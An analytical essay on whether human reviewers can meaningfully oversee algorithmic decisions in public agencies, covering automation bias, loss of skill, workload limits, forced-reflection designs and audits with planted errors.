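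The inexperienced doctors in Norway followed a similar but milder pattern. With AI, they found polyps in 39.5% of examinations, up from 31.9%. After the AI was removed, the rate was 36.3%, but almost all of the remaining improvement disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for which doctor had performed each examination. The three doctors with the lowest starting rates had performed few of the examinations in this last phase, which raised the group's average. The AI improved the doctors' performance while they used it, but did not make them better at the task or measurably worse, although those three performed 25 or fewer examinations each in the last phase, too few to reveal much.

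The OECD doesn't conclude that learners should avoid AI. Tools designed for teaching appear to work better than general-purpose chatbots, presumably because they can make a student attempt an answer before showing one. But agencies buy decision-support software to save officials time rather than to teach them, and it gives a new benefits official the answer as soon as she opens a file.

Her manager may not notice that she is learning little. RTÉ's *Warning over uncritical AI use in education* quotes the OECD's phrase for this problem in schools, a "mirage of false mastery", in which impressive work hides undeveloped skills. The OECD also warns that over-reliance could turn teachers into "supervisors". A teacher who has always used AI to plan lessons has much less to compare its plans with than one who has planned hundreds alone, and so is less able to supervise it. Experiments on schoolchildren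 cannot show how quickly this would happen to adults in a benefit office, so applying it to officials is an inference.

### What an unskilled reviewer can still catch

A reviewer who cannot decide a case without the software cannot recognise many of its errors, but she can recognise some. She could still reject a score calculated as if a dead man were employed. Some advice is easier to check than to produce. An official who would never have found an inconsistency across four years of tax records may be able to confirm it once the software names the two documents that conflict. But checking those documents won't help her find an employer's letter that the software never read, or judge whether the letter makes it unfair to recover a debt.

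Experiments support the link between skill and catching errors. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists coped much better with wrong suggestions than inexperienced ones. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people improved on an AI's results mainly at tasks where they were already better than the AI. In the survey by Lee and colleagues, people said they found it difficult to improve an AI's answers on subjects they did not know.

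Knowing about AI does not seem to be an adequate substitute for knowing the subject. Sánchez reports a trial in which wrong advice from a language model misled doctors trained in AI literacy. An official could therefore understand automation bias, as the EU's AI Act intends, and still not know enough about benefit claims to resist it.

None of these studies followed the same reviewers as their skills faded. The radiologists differed in experience, and Vaccaro and colleagues compared different tasks. The prediction that human oversight will weaken over the years assumes both that less skilled people catch fewer errors and that working with AI makes skilled people less skilled. The evidence for the first claim is fairly good, but the evidence for the second is mixed and comes mostly from one medical procedure.

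An agency could miss the decline if it happened. Official A, in the earlier example, rejected 45 of the system's 100 wrong recommendations and 5 of its 900 right ones. Suppose that five years later she still rejects 5 of the right ones but only 20 of the wrong ones. Her correct decisions fall from 940 to 915 in 1,000, while her agreement with the system rises from 95% to 97.5%.

The agency would record the same agreement rate if A had kept her skill and the system's errors had fallen from 100 to about 44. Managers who estimate the system's error rate by counting staff corrections would conclude that the system was improving. They might then give A even fewer cases to decide for herself.

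## What meaningful human review requires

If managers mistake an official's fading skill for an improving system, their agency doesn't know whether its human review works. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for people to oversee algorithms. He found that these documents rarely cite evidence that people can carry out this oversight.

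### Green's case against relying on oversight

In Green's earlier court and loan experiments with Chen, people could not tell when the software was accurate. Twenty of the documents restrict decisions that a computer makes alone, as Article 22 does, but Green objects that an agency can escape such a rule by adding a token reviewer. Another 14 stress that staff keep their discretion. He thinks this offers little protection, because people so often override an algorithm in the wrong cases. Police in London, for instance, judged a live facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they were.

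The other seven documents require "meaningful" involvement without defining it precisely. They suggest that the reviewer should be able to override the algorithm, understand how it works and consider all relevant information. Green replies that overrides usually make decisions worse, that explanations can increase trust in wrong advice, and that automation bias persists even when people have been trained and clearly told to check.

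He also argues that ineffective oversight does harm by making a bad system look safe. Austria's employment service praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that assesses jobseekers, but when criticized, it called the result only a "second opinion" for staff to review. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief and the companies behind the system all blamed the investigators. The chief himself said the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators could have been more thorough, but they had not chosen the tool.

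Green would keep people involved, but he wants the agency to justify a system before anyone uses it. The agency would first have to rule out uses that violate basic rights, no matter how accurate the system is. Then it would consider how much individual discretion the decision needs and how much trust the algorithm deserves, which depends on how rigorously it has been tested, how open it is to inspection and what is at stake.

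| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm involved as far as research shows a benefit | Only people |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm involved as far as research shows a benefit |

If people were to work with the algorithm, the agency would have to show by experiment that they can oversee it and that decisions improve. It would test members of the public first, then its own staff, and keep monitoring the staff after launch. Finally, it would publish its case and seek democratic approval. Cambridge, Massachusetts, adopted a similar procedure in 2018 that requires city departments to get the city council's consent for surveillance technology.

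The evidence behind Green's pessimism has limits. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a paper on how software developers supervise AI agents, points out that most research on oversight is either conceptual or based on controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. Participants in such studies often have no information that could expose an error. The Allegheny County hotline workers had the county's records and caught many wrong scores, a result that Green mentions only in passing. However, the later research on bail judges supports Green, since about 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm.

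His proposed experiments would therefore need realistic files. An agency that tested its staff on scores alone might conclude that oversight fails, even though its officials would have found the employer's letter in a real file.

Data protection authorities also expect more from oversight than better accuracy. Their international forum, the Global Privacy Assembly (2025), states in a resolution that meaningful oversight makes institutions more accountable and automated decisions easier to contest. *The Human Oversight Fallacy* likewise calls it a necessary safeguard, although it argues that its current form rests on problematic assumptions about human judgement. These arguments support human review only when the reviewer actually considers the case, so the agency must still show that its reviewers do so.

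Democratic approval is a weaker part of Green's proposal, because the Dutch parliament passed the harsh legislation behind the childcare benefits scandal. His rule about the burden of proof is sounder, because the agency has the files, logs and staff, and so can test its own review far more easily than a claimant can.

### Authority, competence and information

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets four conditions for a person to avert a risk reliably. Some action must exist that would avert the risk, and the person must be able to take that action, know when to take it and want to. In a benefits office, this means the official needs authority, competence, information and time, and must be able to disagree without suffering for it. If she records her reasons, others can check what she did.

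The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, turns many of these conditions into office routines. It gives no evidence for the individual measures, so they are best read as sensible proposals.

Reviewers need enough authority to correct whatever is wrong, including the system itself. In 2020 the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. A housing official would have a similar problem if she noticed that the software was refusing nearly every self-employed claimant but could only reverse individual refusals. The EDPS suggests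 giving reviewers "stop-the-line" authority, which would let her halt the whole system while someone investigates.

A competent reviewer can decide the case without the software. The EDPS recommends testing this ability periodically, which would also reveal any loss of skill. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* proposes adding criteria for a reviewer's moral character. This is reasonable in principle, since a prejudiced official can use her discretion to do harm. An agency can test competence with old case files, but it has no comparable test of character.

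The reviewer must also know what the system's labels mean. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes RisCanvi, which predicts reoffending by prisoners in Catalonia. Officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, yet only 18% of the prisoners it rated high-risk went on to reoffend. The system does not show officials that figure. The label may still be useful, because an 18% chance of reoffending could be higher than most prisoners', but an official would be badly wrong to read "high risk" as "will probably reoffend".

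Reviewers need access to whatever the score leaves out. The law firm Fox Rothschild (2025), summarising the EDPS's advice, writes that they need all the information necessary to understand and evaluate the system's decisions. At the housing agency, that includes the employer's letter and an account of what the software does and does not read. A lack of such knowledge can be fatal. The EDPS cites Boeing's 737 MAX, whose automated control system sometimes pushed the nose down unexpectedly. Pilots had too little training and information about the system, and struggled to override it before two crashes in 2018 and 2019.

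The EDPS would protect privacy by masking sensitive data that the reviewer does not need. Masking might also reduce selective adherence, since officials cannot treat a claimant differently because of a surname they cannot see.

### Time

Suppose an official must handle 140 recommendations in a working day of 420 minutes, or one every 3 minutes. If reading a file properly takes 15 minutes, she can review only 28 cases, or 20%. If she also spends 5 minutes writing down her reasons for each, she can review 21, or 15%. The agency would need five officials to read all 140 files, and seven if they also wrote reasons.

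Training and an override button do not change this sum. The agency has to employ more reviewers, review fewer cases or accept that the software is deciding most cases. An agency that buys software to save staff time should subtract the cost of real review from the savings before it signs the contract.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that review comes to exist in name only when reviewers persistently receive more material than they can handle. Its examples come from academic publishing, where researchers check each other's papers before publication. About one in 20 papers accepted by two computer science conferences in 2025 contained at least two references that AI had probably invented. An estimated 21% of the reviews submitted to a 2026 conference were entirely AI-generated, which suggests that some reviewers are also leaving the checking to AI. These figures don't establish that overwork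 was the cause, since reviewers may never have checked references carefully.

The EDPS recommends a maximum workload for each shift, no other duties during oversight, and rest periods after demanding decisions. It does not say how to set the maximum, so an agency with a quota of 140 files a day could nominally comply. Agencies should set the quota by timing how long a competent official takes to read a sample of files without time pressure.

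### Disagreeing without a penalty, and giving reasons

An official who has time to find an error may still keep quiet if disagreeing could damage her career. The EDPS would protect reviewers from reprisals when they halt a system, and would have the agency look for the root causes of a failure before blaming anyone. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) gives a good reason for this: human review arrangements often fail in ways the reviewer cannot control.

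Small obstacles may also discourage disagreement with an algorithm. According to Agudo and colleagues, an official in Catalonia can confirm RisCanvi's risk level with a click but needs a second person's approval to change it. The second check may catch bad overrides, which the research on judges suggests are common, but it also makes agreeing easier than disagreeing. An agency could reduce this imbalance by having the same second person review a random sample of confirmations.

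The EDPS wants organisations to record and analyse every override, and Green would use such records to look for racial disparities. But if only overrides require written reasons, an official who is short of time can save several minutes by agreeing with the score. A fairer form would ask officials to state briefly, whether they agree or override, which document other than the score they relied on and what it showed. "The employer's letter of 3 March explains the drop in income" is harder to write without opening the file than "I considered all the circumstances". Officials should write the answer themselves, without a draft from the software.

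The EDPS lists override frequency and error detection rate as possible measures of performance. Only the detection rate is suitable, since official B in the earlier example overrode the system a respectable number of times, but most of those overrides were wrong.

### Judging before seeing the advice

An agency could require officials to reach their own view before the score appears. Agudo and colleagues tested this in two online experiments with simulated defendants. In the first, 150 people from Spain read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated the defendant's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. Half gave their own judgement before seeing a supposed AI assessment, and half saw the assessment first. In the third case, the assessment contradicted the witness statements.

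In that case, 66.2% of those who judged first rated the defendant correctly, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen the AI's wrong answer. But those who judged first then saw the AI's answer and had to confirm or change it. At that step, only 43.2% of them gave the correct rating, compared with 34.2% of the other group, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

Few people in either group simply accepted the AI's wrong rating. Of the 74 who judged first, 32 finished with the correct rating, 10 with the AI's, and 32 with "medium". The AI's error seems to have led people to doubt what they had read more than to defer to the AI. This is closer to the weak claim about lost judgement than to the strong one, although the distinction would matter little to a defendant.

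The second experiment had 260 participants, nine cases and clearer witness statements. When the witnesses pointed to innocence and the AI to guilt, participants who judged before seeing the AI's answer put the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100 on average, compared with 28 for those who had already seen it. Once both groups had the advice, 31.3% of the first group and 29.5% of the second were right in all three cases where the advice was wrong. These rates are compatible with getting most individual cases right, because someone who is right two-thirds of the time will get all three right only about 30% of the time. Participants gave their own judgements on a scale of 0 to 100 but their AI-assisted answers in three categories, so the experiment cannot measure exactly how much the advice reduced accuracy.

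The participants were members of the public, and nobody's liberty depended on their answers, but the result fits the finding that six radiologists gave up correct readings after seeing bad advice. A first judgement is useful mainly if it is still on record after the official changes her mind. Agudo and colleagues suggest that the human decide, the AI offer a second opinion, and a separate auditor or committee settle disagreements.

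They did not test this arrangement, but the earlier example of the official who judged 100 housing claims before seeing the software's answers gives an idea of the work involved. She and the software disagreed on 30 claims, so a third person would have to read those 30 files. If that person always chose correctly, the number of right decisions would rise from 79 to 90. Nobody would recheck the 10 claims that the official and the software both got wrong. The official would also have to read every file herself, so the agency would save no reading time.

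### Prompts that force reflection

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three kinds of cognitive forcing on 199 people recruited online. For each photograph of a meal, participants identified the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI made suggestions that were wrong a quarter of the time.

Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to decide first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it. The table gives the results for identifying the ingredient.

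| | No AI | Explanation shown at once | Forced reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forced reflection cut over-reliance by a quarter and more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, though people still did much better on those questions without any AI. Overall accuracy barely changed, which implies that forced reflection lowered accuracy when the AI was right, from roughly 72% to 67%. This trade-off may be worthwhile where following wrong advice does far more harm than rejecting right advice.

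The experiment found no significant difference between the three kinds of prompt, so an agency cannot use it to choose between them. Some burden staff more than others. A 30-second delay in each of 140 cases would take 70 minutes, or a sixth of the official's day. Participants also found the forced designs more complex, and those who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. An agency that chose the screen design its staff preferred might therefore pick a less safe one.

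The benefit was also uneven. On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, people who enjoy mental effort improved from 2% to 11% when the AI was wrong. Those who do not enjoy it went from 3% to 6%, a change that could be due to chance. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) adds that too much disruption can increase mental load and make people perform worse.

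The explanations in the meal experiment should have been easy to check. They listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, and its errors came from missing the ingredient that mattered. Anyone who compared the list with the photograph could have spotted the omission, but only 8% of the answers were right. Fok and Weld are probably correct that an explanation must make advice easier to verify, but people also have to verify it. Telling participants how confident the AI was did not significantly help either.

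*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a controlled experiment in which 36 people supervised an AI agent that wrote software. They felt confident but missed hidden defects, because they ran general checks instead of looking for evidence that would show whether this particular work was wrong. A benefits official who confirms that every box on the form has an entry makes the same mistake. She would learn more by asking what could explain the claimant's drop in income and then looking for evidence of it.

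### Second reviewers and training

For decisions with serious consequences, the EDPS recommends that more than one person review the case independently, with a formal way of settling disagreements. If two officials each catch 60% of errors and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 84%, because both miss only 16% (0.4 × 0.4). If they always miss the same errors, the second official adds nothing. Real pairs will usually fall somewhere in between, since both officials have the same training and read the same file.

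For two officials to come near 84%, the second should not know what the first decided, and ideally neither should see the score until both have answered. Skitka's pairs of students worked together and gained nothing from the second person. Because independent review requires both officials to read every case, two officials with 28 readings each can cover only 28 cases between them.

Training costs much less, but the evidence for it is disappointing. Green accepts that training can reduce some aspects of automation bias, but concludes from earlier reviews that it cannot eliminate the bias. Buçinca and colleagues cite research on medical diagnosis in which prompts at the time of the decision improved accuracy more than courses on reasoning errors. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the EU's rules for focusing on making overseers aware of the bias and paying too little attention to the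 design and working conditions that cause it.

Training is more promising when it uses the agency's own failures. The EDPS suggests exercises based on known cases in which the system went wrong. An official who has seen ten refusals of self-employed claimants turn out to be wrong knows what to check in the next one, which she would not learn from a definition of automation bias.

### Auditing with planted errors

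An agency can plant errors to measure how many its reviewers catch. It takes old files for which it knows the right answer, attaches a wrong recommendation to each, and mixes them with the day's work. Each file must contain evidence that exposes the error, since even a perfect reviewer would miss it otherwise. After the reviewer decides, the agency records her decision and which parts of the file she opened, and it withdraws the file before the decision can affect a claimant.

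An audit that plants files with wrong recommendations must also plant files with correct ones. Otherwise, an official who rejected every recommendation would catch every planted error and appear to be the best reviewer.

Suppose an official catches 12 of 20 planted errors, a detection rate of 60%. With so few errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 78%, so she may miss most errors or catch more than three-quarters of them. If she had caught 120 of 200, the interval would be about 53% to 67%.

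A small audit would be a poor basis for promoting or disciplining anyone, and it could easily miss a loss of skill. Official A caught 45% of wrong recommendations at first and 20% five years later. With 20 planted errors in each audit, she would catch 9 and then 4 on average, a difference that could be due to chance.

Larger audits take time from real work. At 15 minutes a file, an official needs 5 hours to review 20 files with planted errors, and just over seven working days to review 200. Testing ten officials on 20 errors each would give the agency a fairly good estimate for the whole office, but tell it little about any one of them. That is enough for most purposes, because the agency needs to know whether its review works before it compares individual officials.

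The EDPS lists planted anomalies mainly as a way to keep reviewers alert, and this complicates their use as a measurement. Officials who know that some files contain planted errors may read more carefully, which benefits claimants, but only while the testing continues. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, because a reviewer who catches every dead man recorded as employed may still miss a misreported wage.

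### Reviewing every case or a chosen few

The official with 140 recommendations has time to read 28 files properly or glance at all 140 for 3 minutes each. Suppose that 14 recommendations are wrong and that she catches 60% of the errors in the files she reads. If she chooses 28 files at random, they will contain 2.8 errors on average and she will catch 1.7, or 12% of the total. Glancing at every file would be better if it caught more than 12% of the errors. But if she can pick files that are likely to contain errors, so that the 28 include half of them, she will catch 4.2 on average, or 30%.

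The quality of selective review therefore depends on which cases are selected. The EDPS would like software to pass cases that do not fit its criteria to a human, such as a benefit claim with conflicting income records, but warns that systems often fail to detect cases they cannot handle. Software can report high confidence in a wrong result, as in the earlier example of the new hospital scanner.

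Systems also differ in how much review they need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* compares two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's. If the housing agency's software behaved similarly, staff would have to review 55 files out of 140 with one system and 41 with the other, a difference of about three and a half hours of reading a day. An agency that compared only the suppliers' accuracy figures would miss this difference in workload.

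A person should review some files whatever the software predicts. These include every case in which the claimant has sent something the program cannot read, because public law requires someone to consider it. They also include proposed refusals, which do the most harm if they are wrong. At the hypothetical housing agency, the software flags 135 of 1,000 claims. One official could read those files in just under five days, compared with almost 36 days for all 1,000.

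The agency would then pay the other 865 claims automatically and have to treat those payments as automated decisions. It would also miss the 10 faulty claims among them. The EDPS gives 10% as an example rate for sampling past decisions. A random 10% of the unflagged claims, or about 87 files, would contain one of the faulty claims on average and none about a third of the time. The sample would still be worth reading because it would show officials what ordinary claims look like and might reveal a sudden rise in errors.

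### When no review can rescue a system

The EDPS advises against deploying a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm. Green agrees that if policymakers expect staff to override an algorithm often, they should improve it or stop using it. Taken literally, this advice would rule out the housing software, because 95 of its 135 warnings concern correct claims.

The rule makes more sense if it depends on what happens when the reviewer does nothing. If a warning reads "recommend refusal", an inattentive official will wrongly refuse 95 claims. The warning could instead read "check the income records", and an inattentive official would then pay the claims. The prediction is no better, but the system no longer relies on her to prevent harm to honest people. Similarly, facial recognition that is wrong 96% of the time might seem tolerable as one lead among many, though Green would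 ban police from using it.

He makes a stronger objection to systems that would be unjust even if they were accurate. If a use of surveillance violates people's rights, better reviewers will only make it harder for critics to argue that the police should not use surveillance that way at all. Reviewing individual files also cannot correct a biased selection, as with the Dutch parents who were suspected partly because of their nationality.

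A reviewer also cannot help if the file contains nothing that could expose an error, or if the decision takes effect before she sees it. If such a decision needs little discretion and tests show that the software is reliable, the agency may do better to automate it openly and provide a proper appeal. If it needs individual judgement, people should make it without the software.

An agency that can pay for only 28 careful readings a day should not let the software recommend 140 refusals a day. It could still use the software's scores to choose which 28 files to read first, and keep paying the other claims until somebody has read them.
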